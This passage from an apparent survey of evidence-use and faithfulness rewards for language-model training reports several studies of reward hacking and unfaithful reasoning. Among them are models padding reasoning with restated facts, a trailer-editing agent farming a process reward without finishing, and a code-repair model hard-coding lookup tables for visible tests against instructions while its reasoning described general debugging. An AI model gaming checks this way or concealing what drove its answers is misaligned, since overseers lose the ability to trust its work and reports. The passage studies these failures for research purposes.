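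These reasons may not be the whole explanation. In one run, rewarding the model directly for giving the passage's answer, when the passage contradicted its memory, gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta also tried giving the model 200 worked examples first, so that the passage's answer would appear in more of its responses. The examples added 2.3 points, but GRPO then added only 0.1. The share of questions with no variation in reward had stayed at about 62% after the examples.

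DPO's training signal was much more direct. Each of its 4,500 training pairs contained an answer that follows the passage and one that follows memory, with the first marked as better. On questions from the same dataset as the pairs, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. The DPO and GRPO runs also differed in training data and length, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training is better than GRPO in general. The citation experiment also used preference pairs, but used a label-free reward to rank them.

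Before training, the model already had the skill that an evidence-use reward needs, which is the ability to follow the passage. Gupta and Gupta found a direction in the starting model's activations that separated the cases where it followed the prompt from those where it followed memory. On 137 questions, adding this direction without any training raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%, compared with 75.9% after DPO. Subtracting the direction from the DPO model removed most of the gain from DPO.

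An answer can follow the passage and still be wrong. In the main test, every answer that follows the prompt is false because the researchers changed the facts. Better grounding also did not improve answers to ordinary questions. After DPO, the HotpotQA score was unchanged on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but fell from 56.6 to 53.6 on a larger model from the same family and by 9.5 points on a Llama model.

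### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

The text rewards described so far score an answer or its citations. A reward can also score each sentence of the reasoning by whether the given text supports it. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls this support context faithfulness and distinguishes it from process faithfulness, which means that a step reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

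Outcome rewards fail to penalize many unsupported steps, because the final answer can still be right. Pham and colleagues had people check 437 pieces of reasoning by ten models, and 49.5% of those with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. The rate may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed.

Unsupported reasoning steps can cause errors on other questions. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions around the unsupported claims. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to these questions were unsupported by the text 59.5% of the time. This is a worst case, since GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each example and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors.

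Nie and colleagues then trained small models with a reward for each sentence of reasoning. A separate verifier gives a sentence +1 if the text supports it and −1 if it does not. These scores apply only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1, so the method is a form of gating.

The models still learned the shortcut of restating facts from the text, which reliably earns +1, while drawing a new conclusion risks −1. In one example, the model had to say which of two films had the director who was born earlier. It repeatedly stated who had directed each film and how this "aligns" with the text. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. The answer check does little to prevent this, because a long list of repeated facts can still end in the right answer.

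To discourage padding, the researchers compare each supported sentence with the earlier ones and penalize it if it means nearly the same thing as one of them. The first repetition of a given sentence loses 0.2, the second loses 0.4, and so on, until the fifth earns nothing. Repeating a fact is still safer than making an inference that the verifier might reject, because the penalty never takes the score below zero. The penalty's trigger rate in training ranged from 9.8% to 15.5%, depending on the model.

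Removing this penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer score only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases lowered it to 54.7. Both versions kept the answer check and resampling, which cuts off a response at its first unsupported sentence and has the model try again from there. Without resampling, the score fell to 54.3, so the sentence rewards account for only part of the method's success.

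On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO with a reward only for correct answers lowered the share of answers supported by the text from 90.1% to 81.8%, while the full method raised it to 91.5%. The full method also had a higher answer score, 73.7 against 69.9. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, rewarding only correct answers lowered the answer score from 44.9 to 38.7, so it is a poor baseline for judging the full method's large gain on that model.

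Pham and colleagues ran a simpler comparison in which they added a step-level reward to GRPO but left out the resampling. The table shows the average faithfulness of the reasoning steps, as judged by a Qwen model, and the answer score on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Task reward | Task and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, faithfulness | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
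| 1.7B, answer score | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B, faithfulness | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4B, answer score | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 8B, faithfulness | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8B, answer score | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

On the smallest model, the task reward more than doubled the answer score but lowered faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6. Scores from a second judge in a different model family fell similarly, from 68.2 to 64.8. Faithfulness also fell on the largest model but rose slightly on the middle one, so outcome rewards do not always make reasoning less faithful. Adding the step reward improved both measures at every size.

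A model can raise an average over steps by adding sentences that restate the text, which is the weakness Nie and colleagues found. Answer scores also improved, so padding is unlikely to explain the whole gain in faithfulness, but the smallest model gained 11 points in faithfulness and only one point on these questions. Pham and colleagues kept the task reward in every trained version, and Nie and colleagues rewarded supported steps only when the answer was correct, so neither study shows what a model would write if it were rewarded only for supported steps.

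## Agents rewarded for finding evidence instead of completing the task

Unlike the model in the cross-source grounding study, an agent chooses its own evidence through a series of actions, such as searching the web or moving through a game. Rewarding the agent for finding evidence can therefore also change how long it keeps looking and whether it finishes the task.

### Curiosity with no task reward

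Reinforcement learning researchers had already trained agents on nothing but discovery. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. Each agent's only reward was for surprise. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the reward is

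r = −log P(next observation | current observation, action)

As the network learns to predict one part of a game, the reward there shrinks, which pushes the agent towards parts it has not yet seen. The researchers also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because that signal reveals part of the task. In Breakout, for example, where a paddle bounces a ball into rows of bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can get a high score.

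In 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers encoded the screen, the curious agents outscored an agent acting at random. Another agent passed several levels of Super Mario Bros. Beating random play doesn't take much skill, but in some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score. In Breakout, each broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the game brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to avoid losing.

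Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity can raise an agent's score because game designers build games in which exploring leads to progress. The agent could do worse than random play when the score had little to do with exploration or when the agent explored inefficiently, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Unlike potential-based shaping with no task reward, curiosity favours some behaviours over others, but only the game's design connects those behaviours to the score.

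An agent can also collect this reward indefinitely from noise. Suppose a maze contains a television, and each press of the remote shows one of 30 equally likely pictures. Even a perfect predictor gives the next picture a probability of 1/30, so the agent earns ln 30, or about 3.4, for every press, no matter how many times it has pressed before. It earns almost nothing for walking down a corridor that the predictor has learned. Burda and colleagues built a maze with a television that the agent controlled, and found that an agent can reward itself by creating randomness, without making any progress.

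The way the method represents the screen determines what counts as surprising. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. One of the better encodings kept only the features that help infer the agent's action, which should filter out some noise that the agent can't influence. This encoding protects less against the television, because the agent's actions change the picture.

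### Guiding an agent's gaze

A curious agent gets no guidance about which parts of a scene matter. Two robotics methods provide it, one from people and the other from the robot's own results.

In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked people to click on the parts of an image that matter for a task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. They trained a network to predict maps of these parts for new images and used the maps to train the robot's vision encoder. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate of a robot with a Transformer encoder rose from 48% to 57% when the maps were used only to train the encoder, and to 65% when the robot also received a map for each new image.

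With an older type of encoder, the map of important places helped the robot only when it was added to the full image. The robot succeeded 46% of the time with ordinary images and 58% with the map added as an extra layer. Using the map to mask out the rest of the scene lowered success to 36%, and using only the map lowered it to 5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the map doesn't show the exact position of the gripper, which the robot needs for fine control.

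The second method, described by Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, needs no human maps. It gives the robot a single oval region of focus, described by five numbers, and learns where to put it by comparing similar scenes that led to different total rewards. If two scenes look alike but only one led to success, the features that distinguish them probably matter. For each scene, the method finds a similar one with a higher total reward and another with a lower one, and minimises

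L = max(0, D(scene, better) − D(scene, worse) + α)

where D is the distance between two scenes after the focus has been applied, and α is a margin. The robot learned some simulated tasks with up to 2.52 times less experience than the same algorithm needed without this addition.

Both methods still rely on a signal about the task. Lee and colleagues use the task reward both to train the robot's actions and to choose which scenes to compare. If every attempt earned the same total reward, there would be no better and worse scenes to compare. Liang and colleagues train the simulated robots on task rewards, and their real robot copies expert demonstrations, which show it what to do as well as where to look.

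### Search agents trained on retrieval first

When a language agent answers questions by searching, its choice of what to look up is the counterpart of gaze. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined a three-billion-parameter search agent rewarded only when its final answer exactly matched the reference. In 23.4% of its runs, the agent didn't search at all, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. The retrieved text contained the right answer in 43% of these runs and 64% of the others. The gap shows that outcome training had left plenty of room for better searching. It doesn't prove that bad searching caused the failures, since hard questions may lead to both.

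DeSA trains searching and answering in two stages. In stage 1, a run gets a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved and 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's final answer. Stage 2 switches to the ordinary outcome reward. The table compares the smaller agent after each stage with one trained on the outcome reward throughout. "Recall" is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained a correct answer.

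| | Outcome reward only | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with faulty searching | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Recall | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact-match accuracy | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

After stage 1, the agent found the answer more often than the outcome-trained agent but answered correctly less often. With longer training on retrieval, recall kept rising, but accuracy peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, probably because rewarding a successful search also reinforces whatever the agent writes afterwards, even a wrong or badly formed answer. Stage 2 could restore accuracy, but agents that entered it after the drop needed much more training and learned less steadily.

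The retrieval reward still requires an answer key, because it is based on whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer. Wang and colleagues also recommend using the accuracy curve to decide when to end stage 1, which requires known answers too.

The final gain is smaller when each of the seven test sets counts equally, with DeSA at 36.3% and outcome-only training at 33.6%. More than half of that difference comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The order of training accounts for part of the gain, since an agent trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards from the start reached 35.0%. On a seven-billion-parameter model, DeSA scored 41.8% and outcome-only training scored 39.6%.

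Applying a retrieval reward only to the search queries keeps it away from the answer more precisely. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 questions from linked facts and recorded which passages supported each fact. They credited a search for each newly covered fact. Adding this credit to the reward for the whole run raised the average answer score from 51.3 to 52.6, while giving it only to the words of the query that found the passage raised the score to 54.3.

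On a separate set of annotated questions, the agent that received credit for its queries found more of the evidence than the outcome-trained agent, but when both had found the same amount, they answered about equally well. The retrieval credit improved the agent's searching, while the outcome reward, which the researchers kept throughout, trained it to answer correctly. The method requires knowing in advance which passages a question needs.

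### How much the outcome reward can do alone

These gains depend on the quality of the outcome-only baseline. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, retrained four published methods with the same code, questions and documents. Search-R1 uses only the outcome reward. The other three also score individual steps:

- GiGPO compares actions that different runs took from similar situations.
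- Tree-GRPO branches a run partway through and compares how the branches end.
- IGPO rewards each search according to how much it raises the model's probability of the known correct answer.

The table gives average exact-match accuracy on five test sets. "Native" and "simple" refer to the format of the agent's search commands. The native format matches the one the model's developers used.

| Model and command format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
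|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple | 42.4 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple | 39.6 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple | 45.5 | 43.5 | 40.5 | 29.7 |

The plain outcome reward came first in three of the five settings but last in one of the others, three points behind the best method. The command format mattered as much as the method, and changing the format moved Search-R1's score on Qwen3-8B by seven points.

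Only IGPO rewards evidence directly. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO distribute credit for the final result among the steps, so their scores are of little use for judging evidence-use rewards. IGPO almost matched the outcome reward on the strongest model but did very badly on two of the others. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suggest that the probability a weaker model assigns to the right answer is too noisy to show whether a search helped.

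Training with IGPO also made Qwen3-8B search too much. On questions held back from training, the agent searched three times on average, and 40% of the documents it found at each step had already appeared. Search-R1 averaged two searches, with 4% repeats. When the researchers gave IGPO's search histories to the untrained model and asked for the next query, 36% of the documents it found were repeats. Much of the redundancy therefore seems to come from continuing to search after finding the useful documents. The researchers attribute the extra searching to training runs with wrong answers, where the outcome reward is close to zero and the credit for searching dominates the update.

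The outcome reward also had weaknesses. In the same test of single queries, the untrained model found 41.7% of the supporting documents, while the Search-R1 agent found 37.2%. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that rewarding answers doesn't reliably teach searching. GiGPO raised the share from 40.0% to 49.6%, though its agent also searched fewer times.

Part of the problem was the document collection. Many studies use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacked at least some of the annotated evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Search-R1's agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably often from memory. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, so only the other 866 provided a training signal. Training may therefore have rewarded lucky recall on nearly a tenth of the questions.

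Adding the missing documents raised the scores of all four methods by 2 to 6 points, which was more than the differences between the methods. When the researchers instead removed the affected questions, the choice of collection changed scores by about a point at most. As with the artificial plots of Ye and colleagues, better training data helped models trained with an outcome reward learn the intended skill.

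DeSA's experiments used the same 2018 collection, and one of its two training sets was among those with missing documents. Its retrieval reward gives no credit for an answer recalled from memory, so it may have helped partly by offsetting a problem caused by the missing documents. Nobody has repeated the comparison with those documents restored.

### Reading retrieval from hidden states

An answer from memory is only a problem if the memory is unreliable, and searching for something the model already knows wastes time. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, reward an agent for searching when it needs to and for using what it finds. They train two probes on the model's activations:

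- The necessity probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and estimates b, the probability that the model could answer correctly without searching.
- The reliance probe reads them at the final answer and estimates d, the probability that the answer would change if the retrieved text were deleted.

The researchers label the training examples using two tests. They first run the model without search, then rerun it from just before its answer with the retrieved text removed. Once trained, the probes estimate the results of both tests without running them for every response.

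A correct answer without a search earns 1 + 0.5b. A correct answer after searching earns 1 + 0.6d(1 − b), minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once. A wrong answer in a valid format earns 0.05, so the b and d terms apply only to correct answers, which is another form of gating. The table shows the rewards for two questions.

| Response | Model needs to search (b = 0.1) | Model knows the answer (b = 0.9) |
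|---|---|---|
| Correct, one search, relies on the text (d = 0.9) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Correct, one search, ignores the text (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Correct, no search | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The paper derives one case in which GRPO's normalisation weakens this design. If every response in a group is correct and follows a single search, b is the same for all of them and has practically no effect on the advantages. Training then favours, at full strength, the responses that rely most on the retrieved text, even when the model could have answered correctly without it.

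The probes also go out of date because training changes what the model knows, how it searches and how its activations represent both. Cheng and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates to the smaller of two models, the reliance probe had an AUC of 0.59 and the necessity probe 0.48 without refitting, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 with refitting. The researchers therefore generate new labels from 300 separate questions and refit both probes about every 25 updates. Only the necessity labels require correct answers, because the reliance labels just compare two of the model's own answers.

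Stale probes lowered accuracy only slightly, probably because most of the reward still came from correct answers. On questions that combine several facts, the smaller model scored 36.8% with refreshed probes and 35.7% without them. It searched 2.8 times per question with refreshed probes and 3.2 times without them. Removing the reliance term lowered accuracy to 35.4% and cut searches to 2.0 per question, but it also made the agent's answers respond much less consistently to changes in the evidence.

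Search-G1 gave the smaller model an accuracy of 45.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 35.2% for a version of Search-R1 that had a bonus for answering directly. It also used fewer searches, averaging 2.1 instead of 3.3. The best of the other trained methods scored 43.7%, and Search-G1's lead over it was small enough to be due to chance.

Grounding improved only modestly on this test because there was little left to improve. When the researchers replaced the fact that gave the answer, the Search-R1 agent kept its original answer in only 4.9% of cases, and the Search-G1 agent in 3.4%. Human checkers also compared Search-G1 with an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge on the same 600 questions. They found that 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% of the other agent's.

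### The video editor that kept looking

The clearest failure of a reward for evidence-gathering comes from a much longer task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and tested the agents on films left out of training. The four types of task were choosing clips, putting them in order, trimming them to length (the "rough cut"), and adding sound and transitions (the "fine cut"). The agent could inspect frames, analyse audio and run editing software for up to 100 turns before delivering a file.

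The outcome reward scored that file, partly by comparing it with the real trailer, and a missing or invalid file earned zero. The process reward came from a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated each turn. A turn earned +1 for new relevant information supported by what the agent had observed, for a verified correction, or for an edit that clearly advanced the task. Routine steps earned 0 and errors earned −1. This is broader than an evidence-use reward, but it pays for gathering evidence whatever the quality of the final result. The researchers combined the two as

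A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

where A_process compares each turn's rating with the ratings of other runs at the same turn. One agent trained with λ fixed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. For another, the researchers reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30. The fixed-weight score for ordering clips is worked out from the overall average.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
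|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing clips | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering clips | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Runs cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per run | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

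With the fixed weight, 44.1% of runs hit a limit on turns or length, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never settled on a result. It took 85 turns on average to order a handful of clips, while the untrained model took 15. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, a clear case of reward hacking. Its score for choosing clips was 0.482, well below the untrained model's and almost the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every clip.

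Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that the agent overused habits that had helped it early on, such as inspecting the footage, until it used up its budget. The scoring rule may also have discouraged finishing. Suppose that at turn 20, four of eight runs inspect a new clip and earn +1, while the other four write their answer file. If the judge treats writing the file as routine, those turns earn 0, and after normalisation and weighting, their advantage drops by about 0.47. A good outcome score can outweigh that, but the process reward alone would train the agent to delay writing its answer.

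Reducing the weight to zero largely reversed the damage. The second agent continued from the first agent's state at update 20, so the two differed only in their training after that point. On the three shorter task types, the second agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training, so the process reward made little difference there in the end. On the fine cut, it scored 0.293, compared with 0.201.

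The fine cut may have benefited because its runs are long and uneven. The process judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on the fine cut as good and 36% as bad, while on the other tasks good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. An outcome reward can't separate the useful steps in such a run from the mistakes. Even training with the fixed process weight beat outcome-only training on this task, despite the many unfinished runs.

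The outcome reward also raised the number of images the agent viewed per run from 32 to 84, while its tool calls fell. The fixed process reward raised the number of images to 144, but scores were lower on everything except the fine cut.

Each figure comes from a single training run, tested four times on every task, so differences as small as 0.568 against 0.559 mean little. The collapse in completed runs is far too large to doubt on those grounds. The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after watching the outcome score, much as DeSA uses the accuracy curve to end its retrieval stage. A developer without an outcome score would have seen the process reward improve throughout, but could still have counted the unfinished runs, since that doesn't require knowing what a good trailer looks like.

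## Whether these rewards make models more honest

Calling a model "more honest" could mean that it uses the right evidence, reports truthfully what it used, or admits when it doesn't know. Some of the vision methods improved the use of evidence. After training with EASE, for example, a model's answers depended more on the relevant parts of the image. But with one version of *Evidence-RL*, the model kept answering from the picture while its written reasoning shrank to a few words, so better use of evidence doesn't guarantee a better account of it. SelfCite came closer to training truthful reports, because it rewarded a model for citing the sentences that its statements depended on.

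### Whether the written reasoning matters

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether a model's reasoning produced its answer, as people who read the reasoning usually assume.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. Then

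CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where p_T is the probability with the full reasoning and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with those probabilities. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 throughout the first three quarters of the reasoning and 0.9 after that. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 for the early cuts and 0 for the late ones, so CIR is about 0.28. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0, because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

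Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the explicit answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with an outcome reward. CIR fell on 19 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

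A model may score low because it doesn't need to reason in words, rather than because it is hiding its real method. To check, the researchers retrained the model and made it answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the version that didn't. Where at least one measure was high, reasoning added 18 points. The reasoning on the low-scoring tasks therefore didn't improve accuracy, but a reader could easily mistake it for how the model reached its answer.

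Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with the same weight as correctness, largely fixed the problem. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could get a perfect SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gain remained. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, giving the model 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training.

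Yu and colleagues never used either measure as the only reward. Neither measure distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that wrote a random number in its reasoning and copied it into its answer would have a high CIR. On tasks where the starting model was almost always wrong, adding the measures to the outcome reward didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Naming what changed the answer

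A model's reasoning can influence its answer and still omit something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint from the user. Researchers can detect such omissions by editing the prompt. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or phrase into each question and compared the model's decisions with and without it. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" makes the model decide that Jordan wants to take credit, the word influenced the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

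The model first makes its decision, then receives that decision in a new context and explains it. GRPO trains only the explanation. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would receive an average reward of 0.5.

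The researchers measured the correlation between whether a word or hint influenced the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. The correlation is 0 for any fixed habit, such as always or never mentioning hints, and 1 if the model mentions exactly those that influenced it. For random single words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 on Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 on Qwen3-8B. For hints about what the user or somebody else believes, the reported correlations after training are 0.66 and 0.61. If errors are split evenly between omissions and false mentions, a correlation of 0.66 means the explanation is right about 83% of the time, and 0.40 means about 70%. The figures for hints are less certain because the paper reports identical ones for a separate supervised experiment, which may be a copying error.

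The trained models also disclosed influences when tested on datasets they had not trained on, with correlations of up to 0.69. Transfer to a new kind of edit was much weaker. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints. Llama trained on hints did not show the same effect on random words, and neither did Qwen in either direction.

The experiment neither rewarded nor measured task accuracy, so it's unclear whether training made the model's decisions better or worse. The influence labels came from the model as it was before training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards those labels. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion.

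In the supervised experiment, the same researchers trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to answer fairly accurately but still left the influence out of their ordinary explanations, so recognising an influence and reporting it seem to need separate training.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between a model's reasoning and the answer that users see. A model trained to acknowledge a user's suggestion in its reasoning did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers scored only 0.50. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on suggestions that influenced the model and those that didn't, so guessing gives 0.50.

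The researchers' own method, CREDIT, trains the line that users read at the end of each answer, where the model names the information it relied on or writes "none". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggested answer. They count the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given that answer but now gives it at most once. They count it as non-influential if the model hadn't followed it, or still gives the same answer at least three times. They then correct the last line to match the result, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected text. This is supervised training, not a reward, but it uses the same kind of evidence as a dependence reward.

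On Qwen3-8B, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model disclosed none of the suggestions that had influenced its answers. After training, it disclosed 86% of them, but it also named the suggestion in 14% of cases where it had made no difference, up from 1%. A control that attached the same statements to the wrong examples stayed at 0.50, so learning the format doesn't explain the gain. On a larger set of questions, three models trained with CREDIT scored 0.79 to 0.81, while eleven leading commercial models without this training scored 0.50 to 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, disclosed only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer.

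However, much of this score is easy to get. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model that gives a wrong suggested answer has usually been influenced by the suggestion. A harder test covers only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule performs at chance. On this test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

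The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy when it received the same answers in different ways. Training with the full version of CREDIT included user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI, but not the formats in the last three rows.

| Source of the suggested answer | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
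| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on one source taught the model to name that source and ignore the others. Training on four sources transferred to two of the three new types, but the gains shrank to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise when the researchers reworded the prompts. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version of Cheah and colleagues' reward. Results stayed at chance, but Zhou and colleagues left out parts of the original set-up and drew no conclusion from the test.

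CREDIT tracked task accuracy but didn't train for it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy went from 59% before training to 57% after when the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, and from 87% to 86% when the suggestion was correct.

Neither method needs the correct answer, because the labels come from comparing a model's answers with and without a piece of text. Cheah and colleagues' experiment is therefore one of the few in which an evidence-based reward that doesn't check answers for correctness directly improved what it targeted. The target was the truth of a report about the model, which can be checked against the model's own behaviour. This check is imperfect, because a suggestion can strengthen an answer without changing it, and the removal test counts that as no influence.

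### Disclosure without better behaviour

A model that reports its influences accurately can still be just as easy to mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, wrong suggestions changed Qwen3-8B's correct answers to wrong ones 19% of the time before training and 18% after. When a user suggested that Patrick Duffy had played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, the trained model agreed and claimed to have relied on nothing, although it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion.

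Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a sharper separation between disclosure and behaviour. They describe faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. A shortcut goes directly from the prompt to the answer. Their methods leave the outcome reward unchanged and alter how GRPO updates the model:

- The update mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program computes the update.
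- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but prevents the update from strengthening attention from the answer to the prompt.
- CoT Gradient (for "chain of thought") lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes it harder to learn a shortcut that relies on the prompt.

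The result is measured by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. A larger share of sensitivity to the prompt suggests a shortcut, and a larger share to the reasoning suggests that the model used its reasoning. These measures were checked on two models given misleading hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, and the sensitivity measures ranked the two models correctly. But with only two models, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time, and another measure in the same study ranked them incorrectly.

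The main test was code repair. A four-billion-parameter model received a faulty program and some visible tests, and earned its reward by passing those tests. It could pass by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table that returns a stored answer for each visible test input. In the paper's worked example, the prompt included an explicit instruction not to write a lookup table.

Every version still learned to use a lookup table to pass the visible tests. The pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden ones. After ordinary training, the lookup table almost never appeared in the model's reasoning, which described general debugging instead. The gradient mask didn't help, but with the other three methods the lookup table appeared much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

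The term "disclosure" fits some of these responses only loosely, because the main measure counts reasoning that contains lookup code, whether or not the model describes it as a trick. In the worked example, the model introduces the lookup table in its reasoning as "a corrected version". The submitted program contains the same table, so the reasoning adds little in this task. It would matter more where the final answer doesn't reveal how the model got it, such as when the answer is a single number.

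Disclosure did not come with better behaviour here because the reward depended only on the visible tests. A response that shows the lookup table in its reasoning gets the same reward as one that leaves it out. Changing how the update reaches the weights can move the shortcut into the reasoning, but the shortcut still gets full reward. Discouraging it would take a different reward, such as one based on hidden tests. The reverse is also possible, since on some of Yu and colleagues' tasks the model got better at answering while its reasoning had almost no effect on the answers.

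Under some conditions the same methods did change behaviour. Jia and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess without mentioning it. All four methods made the model mention the guess in its reasoning more often, and CoT Gradient also made it substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

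That improvement didn't carry over to a larger test, in which a seven-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics without hints and wrong hints were added afterwards. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as the ordinary one. When it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time by the looser of two measures, while the ordinary model's rate declined over training. Both models were equally accurate without hints.

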